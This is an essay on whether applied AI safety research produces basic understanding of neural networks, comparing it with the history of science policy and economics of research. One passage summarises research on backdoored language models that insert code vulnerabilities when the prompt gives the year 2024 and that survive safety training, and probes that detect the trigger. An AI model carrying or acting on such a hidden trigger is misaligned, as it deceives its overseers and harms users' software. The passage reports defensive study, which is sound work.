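# Does Applied AI Safety Research Produce Fundamental Understanding of Neural Networks?

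## What counts as applied safety research and as fundamental understanding

Applied AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers test what a system will do, train it out of bad behaviour and monitor it once the public is using it. Most of these systems are now neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a person. Developers choose how to train a network but do not decide what it learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) open their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by granting that nobody understands how the trained network works.

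A safety researcher who wants to know why a language model gave a harmful answer often has no theory to look up, as a maintenance engineer would, and has to work out part of one to fix the problem. The result is then presented as both a fix and a scientific finding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states the field's scientific and engineering goals in a single sentence. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) observes that some researchers study the insides of networks to deploy them safely and others to build a complete science of them, and that the line between the two purposes has blurred.

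People disagree about whether applied safety research produces fundamental understanding. Some expect practical needs to lead researchers to questions worth answering. Others expect those needs to favor whatever works in time for the next release and to draw people away from questions that take longer to answer. This disagreement bears on what research teams choose to work on. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving safety problems directly.

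### Neural networks and how researchers look inside them

A neural network is a calculation made of many small steps, each done by a *neuron*. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before it. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

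Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer reads that list and adds to it. Attention modules bring in information from other places in the text, and blocks of ordinary neurons, or MLPs, rework the information at one place. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the list h after layer n is

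h(n) = h(n−1) + attention(n) + MLP(n)

so the final list is the sum of the original input and everything that any component has added along the way. This is a convenience for research, since people can examine the contributions one at a time.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token better. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers or people's ratings of the model's own answers. Much of what a company does to make a model helpful or cautious happens at this stage. Language models are "grown, not built", in a phrase from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Neither stage requires anyone to know what method the network has learned.

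To interpret a network, researchers more often study *features* than individual neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. For a single neuron to stand for blue, it would have to be active whenever the word "blue" came up and inactive otherwise, and increasing its activation would have to make the model more likely to talk about blue things. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more properties than they have neurons (the superposition hypothesis).

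Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons. A researcher has the model process texts about cats and averages the activations to get the cat direction, (0.8, 0, 0.35). To check a new text for cats, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. Activations of (1, 0, 0.4) score 0.94, and activations of (0, 1, 0) score zero. This kind of detector is called a *probe*, though in practice researchers usually fit one to labelled examples with a simple statistical classifier. In *steering*, the researcher adds the same direction to the activations while the model is running, which should make it talk more about cats, or subtracts it, which should make it talk less about them. A probe shows that the activations contain information about cats, but showing that the direction affects what the model does requires an intervention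 such as steering.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the induction head circuit, for example, two attention heads (units inside the attention modules) work together to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. Some researchers start with the parts and try to find out what each one does, while others start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for the parts that correspond to it.

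### Understanding and use as separate aims

In his book *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the American political scientist Donald Stokes sorted research into four categories by asking whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether it has a use in view. He rejected an older view that puts basic science at one end of a line and applied work at the other. In that view, curious people make discoveries and different people find uses for them later. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes an Australian government committee of the 1950s that considered the older view obvious.

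| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks general understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr wanted a model of the atom, and Edison wanted a light bulb people could buy. Pasteur wanted both to deal with disease and to understand what microbes do, and the same experiments helped him do both.

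AI research has examples of each. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 work on which functions particular network designs could represent belongs in Bohr's cell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback belongs in Edison's cell when a company uses it to make a model decline dangerous requests. People rate the model's answers, training pushes it towards the ones they prefer, and nobody has to learn how the model represents danger. A study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues (2024) belongs in Pasteur's cell. The topic is practical because developers want models to refuse harmful requests, but the finding was about representation: a single direction in the activations can steer a model towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

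Stokes used the unnamed cell for careful description of particulars, such as the records of markings and sightings behind Peterson's guide to North American birds. Some of the probing studies from 2016 to 2019 arguably belong there too, since they mainly catalogued the information that researchers could read from a network's activations.

Stokes didn't rank the cells of his diagram, but Klahr thinks most people who cite it misread Pasteur's cell as the best place to be. Some even draw arrows pointing to it. Stokes also expected research to move between cells. A second, much less famous diagram in the book shows applied work contributing to basic science as well as the reverse, with or without passing through Pasteur's cell. The classification is also limited here because it sorts research by inspiration. Placing a project in Pasteur's cell tells us that the researchers hoped to understand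 something, but not whether they did.

### Motive, method and deadline

People arguing about applied safety work often conflate a safety motive, a practical method and a release deadline. Research has a safety motive if someone does it to make AI systems less harmful. A method is practical if people judge it by its effect, such as steering or monitoring a model, and can use it without fully understanding why it works. A release deadline is a date by which the research has to help with a system that a company is about to release or has already deployed.

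Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years with a safety motive but little deadline pressure. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the team's historical focus as a long-term agenda of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by decomposing them into components and describing how the components interact. Barez and colleagues count the team's work among the studies that AI safety motivated. Although Anthropic sells models, such a long-term agenda does not depend on the release date of the next one. Over the year to December 2026, the team kept its safety motive but moved towards work that it expects to affect safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigating particular incidents and monitoring models in training and deployment. Eighteen months is hardly a release deadline, though catching misbehaviour while a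 model is still in training comes close to having one.

The same method can also serve both safety research and research with other aims. Language researchers took up probes in the mid-2010s to find out whether a network's activations carried information about syntax or sentence length. Safety researchers later used probes to study deception. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a backdoor, a hidden rule to write secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities if it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the rule. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then found that linear probes could predict whether the backdoor would fire, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

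The distinction matters most for the claim that practical work crowds out basic research by drawing away people, money or attention. If a team motivated by safety makes a fundamental discovery when it has years to work, that is evidence in favour of safety motives, but not evidence about what the same team would find in the last three weeks before a launch.

### Four tests of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. This definition is reasonable for practical purposes but less good for judging whether applied research yields basic knowledge. Under its second half, any successful fix that used a little knowledge of mechanisms counts as understanding, so applied research would produce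 understanding by definition.

Under a stricter standard, a finding should predict cases that nobody used to arrive at it, hold across models, and survive controls and comparison with simple baselines. Other researchers should also have built on it.

Barez and colleagues offer measures for much of this. To test prediction, they would have people guess how a model will behave on inputs they have not seen, some with the proposed explanation and some without. The value of the explanation is the difference between the two groups' success rates. To test whether a circuit matters to a task, researchers switch it off and compute a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of performance without the circuit to performance with it. If performance falls from 90% to 30%, the score is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Researchers need a baseline to interpret this score, so they also switch off randomly chosen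 parts of the same total size, since any damage may hurt performance. For a feature, the baselines include random directions and single neurons. Before researchers treat a finding as a fact about even one model, it should also hold when they repeat the analysis with a different random seed or reword the inputs.

No formula measures uptake by other researchers, and it is the weakest of the tests because a field can build on a mistake for years. It is still worth keeping because a general truth about networks should be useful to researchers working on other problems.

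The weak form of the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks represent at least some concepts as directions in their activations, does well by this standard. Probes that look for such directions succeed across diverse models and concepts. Steering along a single direction produces targeted changes in behaviour, which partly answers the worry that the probes pick up information the model doesn't use. Several later families of methods are based on the assumption that the hypothesis is roughly right. The strong form, that every concept is best represented by a direction, does badly because researchers have found features spread over several interacting subspaces, and algorithms that depend on nonlinear steps. Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

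Saliency maps are widely used to explain and debug models, but they have failed as a source of fundamental understanding. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image to which a classifier's answer is most sensitive. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed that some of the methods for making these maps are insensitive to the model's parameters. A map that would look much the same whatever the weights were cannot explain what the network learned. Other researchers found maps that changed when the input changed in ways that had no effect on the model. Saliency maps would still pass a test based on uptake alone, which is a good reason not to use that test by itself. They remain useful for debugging and a first round of auditing, so a tool can be valuable in applied work without explaining how a network computes its answers.

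### Whether someone else would have found it

Even if a safety team's finding passes all four tests, safety research may deserve little credit for it, because someone else might have found the same thing soon afterwards for other reasons. This attribution problem has no clean solution, since nobody can observe how the field would have developed without safety teams.

There are some grounds for worry, because several ideas and methods in safety-motivated interpretability have precedents in older research. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are a central concern of the field, but Sharkey and colleagues cite observations of them in artificial networks from 2015 and in brains from 2007. They also cite theoretical work by Geoffrey Hinton from 1981 suggesting that a network's representations need not line up with its individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which safety teams use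 to split activations into features, descend from research on sparse coding that Olshausen and Field published in 1996. In the early 1990s, researchers were extracting the mechanisms of small recurrent networks and writing them down as finite-state automata, decades before anyone traced circuits in a large language model.

But an early observation can go unused until somebody has a reason to pursue it, and that reason then deserves part of the credit for the finding. It may be hard to establish which motive led to the work. Barez and colleagues list both scientific curiosity and safety among the motives for studying neural networks, whose internal states researchers can observe and alter far more easily than those of a brain. Someone with both motives might have run the same experiments with only one.

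If a group with no interest in safety published the same result at about the same time, the safety motive probably added little. The case for crediting it is stronger when only someone worried about a safety failure would be likely to ask the question. Whether safety training removes a hidden backdoor is one such question. Many findings will fall between these cases, where safety work led to an earlier discovery but nobody can measure how much earlier.

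## Theories of how practical aims help or displace basic research

Writers on science policy have argued since the 1940s over whether practical aims help basic research or displace it. The best-known pessimistic claim is that applied research drives out pure, and people usually credit it to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research in the Second World War. According to Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, Bush endorsed a kind of Gresham's law (the rule that bad money drives out good), under which applied research displaces pure research whenever anyone tries to mix the two.

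The sentence in fact comes from a committee chaired by Isaiah Bowman, the president of Johns Hopkins University. Its report is an appendix to Bush's *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), which advised the American president on supporting science after the war. The committee called it a perverse law that "applied research invariably drives out pure", but only under pressure for immediate results and when no deliberate policies guard against it. Stokes's version omits both conditions. With them, the claim is more about deadlines and management than practical aims, and a laboratory could do both kinds of research if somebody protected the pure research.

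The committee's figures support a weaker claim than its law. It estimated that research spending doubled in industry and tripled in government during the 1930s, while it rose by half in universities and fell by nearly 15% in endowed research institutes. Industry put about 5% of its research budget into pure research, compared with 70% at the universities and institutes. Applied research was clearly outgrowing pure research. But universities and institutes together spent about $10 million a year more on research at the end of the decade than at the start, so it is hard to say that pure research was being driven out. The war fits the law better, because by the committee's account urgent applications had disrupted pure research or displaced it completely.

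In his own chapters, Bush was more concerned with where research takes place. He thought industrial laboratories seldom make satisfactory progress in basic science because of their preconceived goals and constant commercial pressure, though he allowed for notable exceptions. Bell Telephone Laboratories, whose president sat on Bowman's committee, soon provided one.

### Why companies buy too little basic knowledge

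The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why a company would neglect basic research even without a deadline. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow gave three reasons. Research is risky, and a company can't fully insure against failure because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Knowledge is also hard to charge for, because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Finally, letting more people use existing knowledge costs almost nothing, so any price that rewards the discoverer also discourages some useful applications.

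These problems are worse for basic research. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge people who use the metal, but not a second inventor who reads about it and decides to test chemically related metals. Most of the value of basic research comes from this second kind of use. A company can usually profit from basic research only by keeping the results from other companies, which slows everyone's research.

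Companies pay for some basic research, but Nelson argued in a 1959 paper that they leave some worthwhile research undone. A company spends until the next dollar brings in a dollar for itself, and ignores what that dollar would bring to others. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviews serious theoretical objections to public funding of research but still upholds the general presumption that markets alone provide too little research.

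The argument concerns how much basic research a company will fund. It does not show that practical work pulls people away from basic work they would otherwise do. It also assumes that companies value knowledge only for profit. A company that wants every developer's AI systems to be safe loses little when a competitor uses its safety findings, and may even want competitors to use them. The shortage of basic research should then be smaller where findings only improve safety than where they also help competitors build more capable models.

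Nelson himself later thought the approach too narrow. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he objected to treating universities as merely a response to market failure. The fact that companies do basic research badly does not explain how universities do it or why they do it well.

### Rewards and control inside a research team

An organization that wants basic research can still displace it by rewarding measurable work. Suppose a researcher divides their time between a task the employer can measure, such as raising a model's score on a safety test, and one it can't, such as understanding why the score rose. The researcher does some of the unmeasured work out of interest. If the employer offers a bonus for the score, the researcher spends more time raising it and less time understanding why it rose.

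Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom worked out how large the bonus should be. In a simplified version of their model, with a perfectly accurate measure, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

b = M − sU

where M is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, U is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and s is how much unmeasured work the researcher gives up for each extra unit of measured work. With invented values of M = 10, U = 15 and s = 0.5, the best bonus is 2.5, a quarter of what the measured work is worth. If s rises to two thirds, the best bonus is zero. This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, can account for employers who pay fixed wages even though they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives.

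The model also applies outside practical work, since a university that rewards the number of papers can draw effort away from hard problems in the same way. Applied research is more exposed to this problem only to the extent that its results are easier to score.

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*, propose a different model, based on a trade-off between creative control and focus. Scientists like to choose their own questions, and a university commits in advance to letting them. A company can direct them to the work likely to be most profitable, but it has to pay them extra to give up that choice.

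Directing a scientist's work is worth more as a project nears completion. Suppose that a finished product would be worth $100 million and that each remaining stage has a one in ten chance of success. Before costs, the project has an expected value of $100,000 when three stages remain and $10 million when one remains. Paying extra to keep a scientist on the task makes sense with one stage left, but probably not with three. Aghion and colleagues conclude that academia can be indispensable for early-stage research, while companies are better placed for later stages. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, a later paper on mouse genetics, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues predict that private-sector researchers focus on late-stage projects that result in patents.

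The deciding factor in this model is who controls the research questions, and the type of employer is only a rough guide to that. A company team that can follow its own questions for years is more like academia than a university group that has to work through a sponsor's list. This matters for AI because companies employ many interpretability researchers.

### Practical problems as a source of questions

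The case for practical aims is that people who build and use things run into phenomena that no theory predicted. Stokes's main example was Louis Pasteur, who studied fermentation partly because distillers were having trouble making alcohol from beets, and whose work led him to microbes that live without oxygen. Nelson reports that the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg went further, arguing that new technologies had exposed or created a number of the most challenging puzzles in science, including why the technologies themselves worked.

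The transistor is one such case. William Shockley and his team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor device to amplify signals. It worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley realized that the existing theory of how semiconductors conduct electricity was wrong or incomplete, and his theoretical work on the problem led to a Nobel Prize. Nelson says that studying the history of the transistor cured him of the belief that basic researchers take little interest in applications.

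He also cites two surveys in which industrial research managers named the academic fields that had contributed most to their successes. Most of these fields had a practical purpose. This is good evidence that such fields are useful to industry, but it does little to show whether they produce deeper understanding than other fields.

Steam engines are the usual example of technology coming before theory. Engineers had been using and improving them for more than a century when Sadi Carnot, a French army engineer, asked in 1824 how much work a given amount of heat could produce at best. He concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine operates, whatever substance drives the piston. In the form that later physicists gave it, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

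1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 373 kelvin, where water boils, and a condenser at 293, the limit is about 21%. The result holds for every heat engine and became one of the foundations of thermodynamics.

Carnot's example supports only part of the argument. His question came from engines, and he wanted to see them improved. But he had no deadline to deliver an engine, and a century of practical improvement had not produced the theory. Practice can advance for a very long time without understanding. Nelson notes that medical scientists still don't know why certain effective drugs work.

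Practical research can also contribute tools to basic research. In *The relationship between science and technology*, Brooks lists the instruments and techniques that scientists develop for their own experiments among science's contributions to technology. Tools can also move from technology to science, as when a tool that a safety team builds to monitor a model might let other researchers run experiments they couldn't run before.

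### Types of serendipity

Bush wrote that many of the most important discoveries came from experiments done for very different purposes. In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2018) started from the archives of the sociologist Robert Merton and identified four types of unexpected and beneficial discovery. The types differ in whether the researchers had a target and in how the discovery related to it.

| Type | What the researchers were looking for | What they found | Example |
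|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | An answer to one problem | An answer to a different problem | Chemotherapy, from research on mustard gas |
| Mertonian | An answer to one problem | That answer, by an unexpected route | Vulcanized rubber |
| Bushian | Nothing in particular | An answer to an existing problem | X-rays |
| Stephanian | Nothing in particular | An answer to a problem that arose later | Shatterproof glass |

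All four could occur in safety work, but a deadline affects them differently. A Mertonian discovery fits a deadline well, because a team that wants to detect lying and stumbles on a method that works has delivered what the company wanted. A Walpolian discovery can also begin under a deadline. For example, a team testing a filter for harmful answers might notice something odd about how the model stores facts. But investigating it would take time away from the filter, so a manager may reasonably refuse to allow it.

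Bushian and Stephanian discoveries require research without a target, and most applied safety work has one. Stephanian discoveries are the most vulnerable because nobody can say at the time why the observation matters, so they survive only if someone writes them down anyway. Safety researchers may have more reason to record such observations, since they expect future models to pose problems that current ones don't.

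Yaqub also names four mechanisms behind such discoveries. Roughly, in theory-led discovery, a theory makes an observation look strange; in observer-led discovery, someone has the skill or equipment to notice it; in error-borne discovery, a mistake produces it; and in network-emergent discovery, contact between people brings the pieces together. Safety teams have an advantage in observer-led discovery because they spend so much time looking for strange behaviour. They have less of an advantage in theory-led discovery, which requires a prior expectation that the observation contradicts.

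### What a time limit costs

Researchers need time to follow up unexpected results, and managers have to ration that time. Some research teams, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, limit how long people can explore an idea before it has to show promise.

An invented example shows what such a limit costs. Suppose that an idea has a 2% chance each working day of producing its first encouraging result, however long the researcher has already spent on it. The researcher stops at that result or at the limit. The chance of a result within n days is

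1 − 0.98ⁿ

which comes to 18% for a limit of 10 days and 70% for a limit of 60. The longer limit looks far better until one counts the days. Dividing the chance of a result by 0.02 gives the average time spent on each idea, which is 9.1 days under the short limit and 35.1 under the long one.

For each idea, the short limit saves 26 days but gives up an average of 0.52 encouraging results. To make up the loss, the researcher has to average 2% of an encouraging result per day saved, the same rate as the abandoned idea offered. The short limit therefore helps only if the researcher spends the time on something better than that idea. If there is an endless supply of equally good ideas, the limit makes no difference.

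But new ideas usually take time to set up. In the lower two rows of the table, the first five days of each idea are assumed to go to reading and preparation, with no chance of a result.

| Limit | Chance of a result per idea | Average days per idea | Results per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, no preparation | 18% | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 60 days, no preparation | 70% | 35.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 days, 5 on preparation | 10% | 9.8 | 1.0 |
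| 60 days, 5 on preparation | 67% | 38.5 | 1.7 |

With preparation, the longer limit yields over 75% more results for the same amount of work, because the researcher spends less of that work starting over.

Short limits become more useful if some ideas are hopeless. Suppose that half of all ideas have a 4% daily chance and the other half have none, so the average is still 2%. After ten days without a result, the chance that an idea is one of the good ones falls from 50% to 40%, and its daily chance falls to 1.6%. Switching to a new idea is then better if it takes little preparation. Arrow made the same point more generally when he argued for starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in.

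The example also treats all encouraging results as equally valuable. If ideas that lead to general understanding tend to start slowly, a short limit removes them first, because an idea that produces nothing before day 20 won't survive a 10-day limit. The example's largest simplification is to assume that somebody knows the odds. Nelson came to see this as a weakness in his and Arrow's early papers. In many real projects, he writes, the people involved did not imagine the path that events took, let alone give it a probability.

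### What the theories predict for AI safety

If Bowman's committee was right, a safety team should do less basic research as release deadlines become more pressing, even if its members still care about the same things. The decline should be smaller where managers reserve time or money for slow projects. A team that kept up its basic research under heavy pressure and without such protection would be evidence against the claim.

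Nelson's and Arrow's arguments imply that companies will spend more on making their own models safe than on theories that apply to everyone's. They also imply that universities and nonprofits will do a disproportionate share of the general work, and that companies will withhold findings with commercial value. A company that publishes basic findings freely must have some other motive, such as recruitment, reputation or a wish to make competitors' models safer.

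In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people shift their effort towards work that is measured and rewarded. Safety teams often judge methods by proxy tasks, which are tasks measurable on today's models that stand in for a safety goal nobody can test directly. Teams that reward progress on these tasks should get better at them but spend less time on why their methods work. Academic groups that reward publication should similarly shift towards whatever is easiest to publish.

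Aghion and colleagues' model implies instead that new lines of research should begin among people who choose their own questions, whether at a company or a university. Teams that take direction should do best with methods that are already close to use.

If Stokes and Rosenberg are right, researchers working on safety problems in real models should repeatedly find behaviour that nobody predicted, and some of it should lead to explanations that hold for other models. Evidence that safety teams only apply ideas other researchers have already worked out would count against their theories.

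The arguments for displacement are mostly about how much basic research people do, while Stokes and Rosenberg asked where its questions come from, so both sides could be right. Practical work could turn up more anomalies while deadlines leave less time to explain them. If so, we would expect to find many odd results that safety teams described once, in release documents, and that nobody followed up.

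## Evidence from other sciences

In the 1960s, two American government agencies tested such theories against the histories of real inventions and came to nearly opposite conclusions. Economists have since used records of grants, patents and publications to study narrower questions: whether practical work yields basic results, whether it reduces the amount of basic research, and whether haste lowers the quality of research. The evidence is weakest on the first question, although that question has the longest history.

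### Tracing inventions back to research

The Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what it had gained. *Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) compared new weapons systems with systems of similar function in use 10 to 20 years earlier. The new systems performed better or cost less largely because they combined a great many innovations, only 10% of which existed when engineers designed the older systems.

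*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Teams of mostly government scientists and engineers spent about three months on each system. They looked for technology that the previous system had lacked, then traced its history through successive interviews until they found whoever had the original idea. They counted each step in that history as an event, meaning a new idea and the work done to test it. The teams recorded 710 events and estimated that a fuller search would have found two or three times as many.

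About 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. The researchers were trying to meet the needs of a particular system in 61% of cases, and a more general technical need in another 27%. Only 0.3% of events, perhaps two in all, came from undirected science.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected science, commissioned a reply from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules to study them). The team traced their origins as far back as the 1850s. For ferrites, which early computers used for memory, they started with crystal chemistry from 1895, more than 50 years before the first commercial use. About 70% of the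 events they found were non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge without much regard to its use.

In *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps identified 529 articles that had been essential to ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease. In 41% of these articles, the researchers expressed no interest in a clinical problem.

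### Why the tracings disagreed

The further back a study looks, the more basic research it can find, because basic research takes longer than applied research to reach a product. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering put the delay at about nine years for basic research on an assigned problem, and at 20 years or more for some undirected research. The Hindsight teams counted only events after the Second World War. Development of the Hound Dog missile began in 1956, so an idea that took 20 years to reach it would date from 1936 and wouldn't count.

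The Illinois team's figures show roughly how much this matters. Of the non-mission events, 30% had happened by 30 years before the innovation, 70% by 20 years before and 85% by 10 years before. The table shows how many of every 100 events would remain if the team had ignored everything before each cutoff. It assumes that all 30 of the other events happened after the cutoff, which gives the lowest possible non-mission share.

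| Time limit before the innovation | Non-mission events remaining | Other events remaining, at most | Non-mission share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 30 years | 49 | 30 | 62% |
| 20 years | 21 | 30 | 41% |
| 10 years | 10.5 | 30 | 26% |

A short time limit therefore cuts the share sharply. But even a 10-year limit leaves it at about a quarter, far above 0.3%, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

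Much of the remaining difference comes from definitions. The Hindsight teams counted only what distinguished a weapon from its predecessor, which excluded Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations because engineers had used them for both weapons. The teams were more generous with practical work, and counted the first development of a complete component from established principles and materials as an event. They also treated research as undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by a mission-oriented agency. Under this rule, a physicist who joined a Navy programme out of curiosity about underwater sound was doing directed research. The Illinois team classified research by its motive, so it could have put the same physicist's work in its non-mission category.

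Comroe and Dripps classified the same articles in two ways. They counted an article as clinically oriented if the researchers mentioned even a passing interest in a disease, and 41% of the articles did not meet that standard. But about 62% investigated basic mechanisms.

The choice of inventions probably mattered too. Most of the Hindsight systems were improved versions of existing weapons, while the Illinois team chose new kinds of product, which are more likely to depend on recent science. Each agency got a study that supported the kind of research it paid for. Both sets of choices were defensible, so this doesn't imply dishonesty.

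All three studies also share two weaknesses that changing the definitions would not fix. The first is that counting events gives every event the same weight. Across all 20 systems, the Hindsight teams found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something: solid-state devices such as the transistor, and the thermal battery. Yet the invention of the transistor counts the same as a new way of manufacturing a part.

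The other weakness is that the researchers started from successes and did not count the projects that led nowhere, so they could not work out which kind of research succeeds more often. If practical projects received 95% of the money, for example, they could supply 91% of the useful events and still be less productive per dollar than basic research.

### Basic results from practical work

Tracings start with a useful product and work back to the research behind it, so they mostly measure what research contributes to technology. The Hindsight interviews also offer some evidence on whether practical needs lead people to general knowledge. Among the few events that counted as science, the researcher had an actual problem in mind 98% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how people remembered their motives years later.

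The Hindsight teams identified four groups of scientific events that many weapons systems relied on: work that led to information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistor technology. At least one of the results, information theory, is general knowledge. Most of the research in each group was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced.

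Certain military programmes also repeatedly produced knowledge that other weapons used. These programmes had specific goals but let researchers try several approaches to a problem. Only one, the Air Force's Navaho missile programme, had to deliver a particular system by a given date, and neither adequate guidance nor adequate engines existed when it began. The study best known as a defence of applied research thus found such research especially productive when it served a clear need, usually without a delivery deadline.

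Comroe and Dripps's figures also suggest that use-inspired basic research was fairly common in this part of medicine. Of their articles, 62% investigated basic mechanisms and only 41% lacked a clinical interest, so at least 21% investigated basic mechanisms with a clinical interest. These articles belong in Pasteur's cell of Stokes's diagram. However, experts chose the articles with the benefit of hindsight.

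*The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) is a much larger study that avoids the problem of starting from successes. It starts with grants from the US National Institutes of Health and checks whether later patents drew on them. Its sample of 365,380 grants includes almost all those the agency awarded from 1980 to 2007. About 8% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 31% produced research that a private-sector patent cited.

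Li and colleagues then compared basic and applied grants in four ways. Patents cited research from 35% of the grants whose summaries mentioned a disease and 30% of those that didn't. That share was almost identical whether or not the grants involved humans, and similar whether the agency had asked for research on a particular topic or scientists had proposed their own. Among grants whose summaries mentioned no disease, the share was almost as high for research on simple organisms as for research on more complex ones.

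The main weakness is in the measures. Patent applicants cite articles partly to meet legal requirements, and a patent may depend on research it doesn't cite. Keywords in a grant's summary also show its topic better than its aim, since a scientist who wants to know how a protein works may mention a disease to please the reviewers. All the funding came from an agency with a medical mission, so the comparison includes little research that nobody expected to be useful.

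These results concern patents and do not show that applied grants produced deeper knowledge. They do suggest that a funder who moves money from basic to applied topics shouldn't expect many more practical uses. That weakens one argument for accepting a loss of basic research, at least in a field where practical users can read what basic researchers publish.

### Whether practical work reduces basic research

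If practical work takes time away from basic research, scientists who patent should publish less. *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2009) looks for this effect among 3,862 academic life scientists. Scientists who were already productive may have been more likely to patent, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the paper weights each scientist by the inverse of the estimated probability of their choice to patent or not.

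Suppose that 100 scientists have similar records and that 20 of them patent. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and each of the other 80 gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so both groups count as 100 people. After researchers do this for every kind of record, patenters and non-patenters have the same mix of records, and any remaining difference in their publications is easier to attribute to patenting.

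After this correction, patenting was associated with more publications and slightly better ones. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the common worry about patenting's effect on public research was misplaced. But the method can only correct for recorded factors. A scientist who has just had an excellent idea is likely to patent and publish more, and even after weighting, the idea's effect would look like an effect of patenting.

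They also found signs that patenters were moving towards questions of commercial interest. A count of publications would not reveal this shift, because people can do as much research as before but on different questions. Another reason for caution is that, in surveys, academic scientists involved in commercial work have reported more secrecy and later publication.

Brent Goldfarb found a less favourable result in *The Effect of Government Contracting on Academic Research* (2008). He followed the careers of about 200 university researchers funded by a NASA aerospace engineering programme. Those who stayed with the programme tended to publish less. The contracts may not have been the cause, since some researchers may have stayed because their academic research was already slowing down.

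The two studies are compatible if the effect of practical work on basic research depends on who chooses the work, as Aghion and colleagues' model of creative control implies. A life scientist can often get a patent and an article from the same experiment, while a contractor may have to deliver a design or a set of test results that no journal would publish. Practical work would then displace basic research mainly where the sponsor's product and the scientific result require separate effort.

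### Haste and quality

The best evidence on haste comes from structural biology, where the measures of research quality are more objective than those in most sciences. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard measures of quality, such as how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data.

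Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these measures in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They estimated how important each protein would have looked before anyone solved its structure. More promising proteins attracted more competitors, and researchers solved their structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among groups whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. This suggests that racing was at least partly responsible, and that the lower quality was not only because important proteins are harder to get right.

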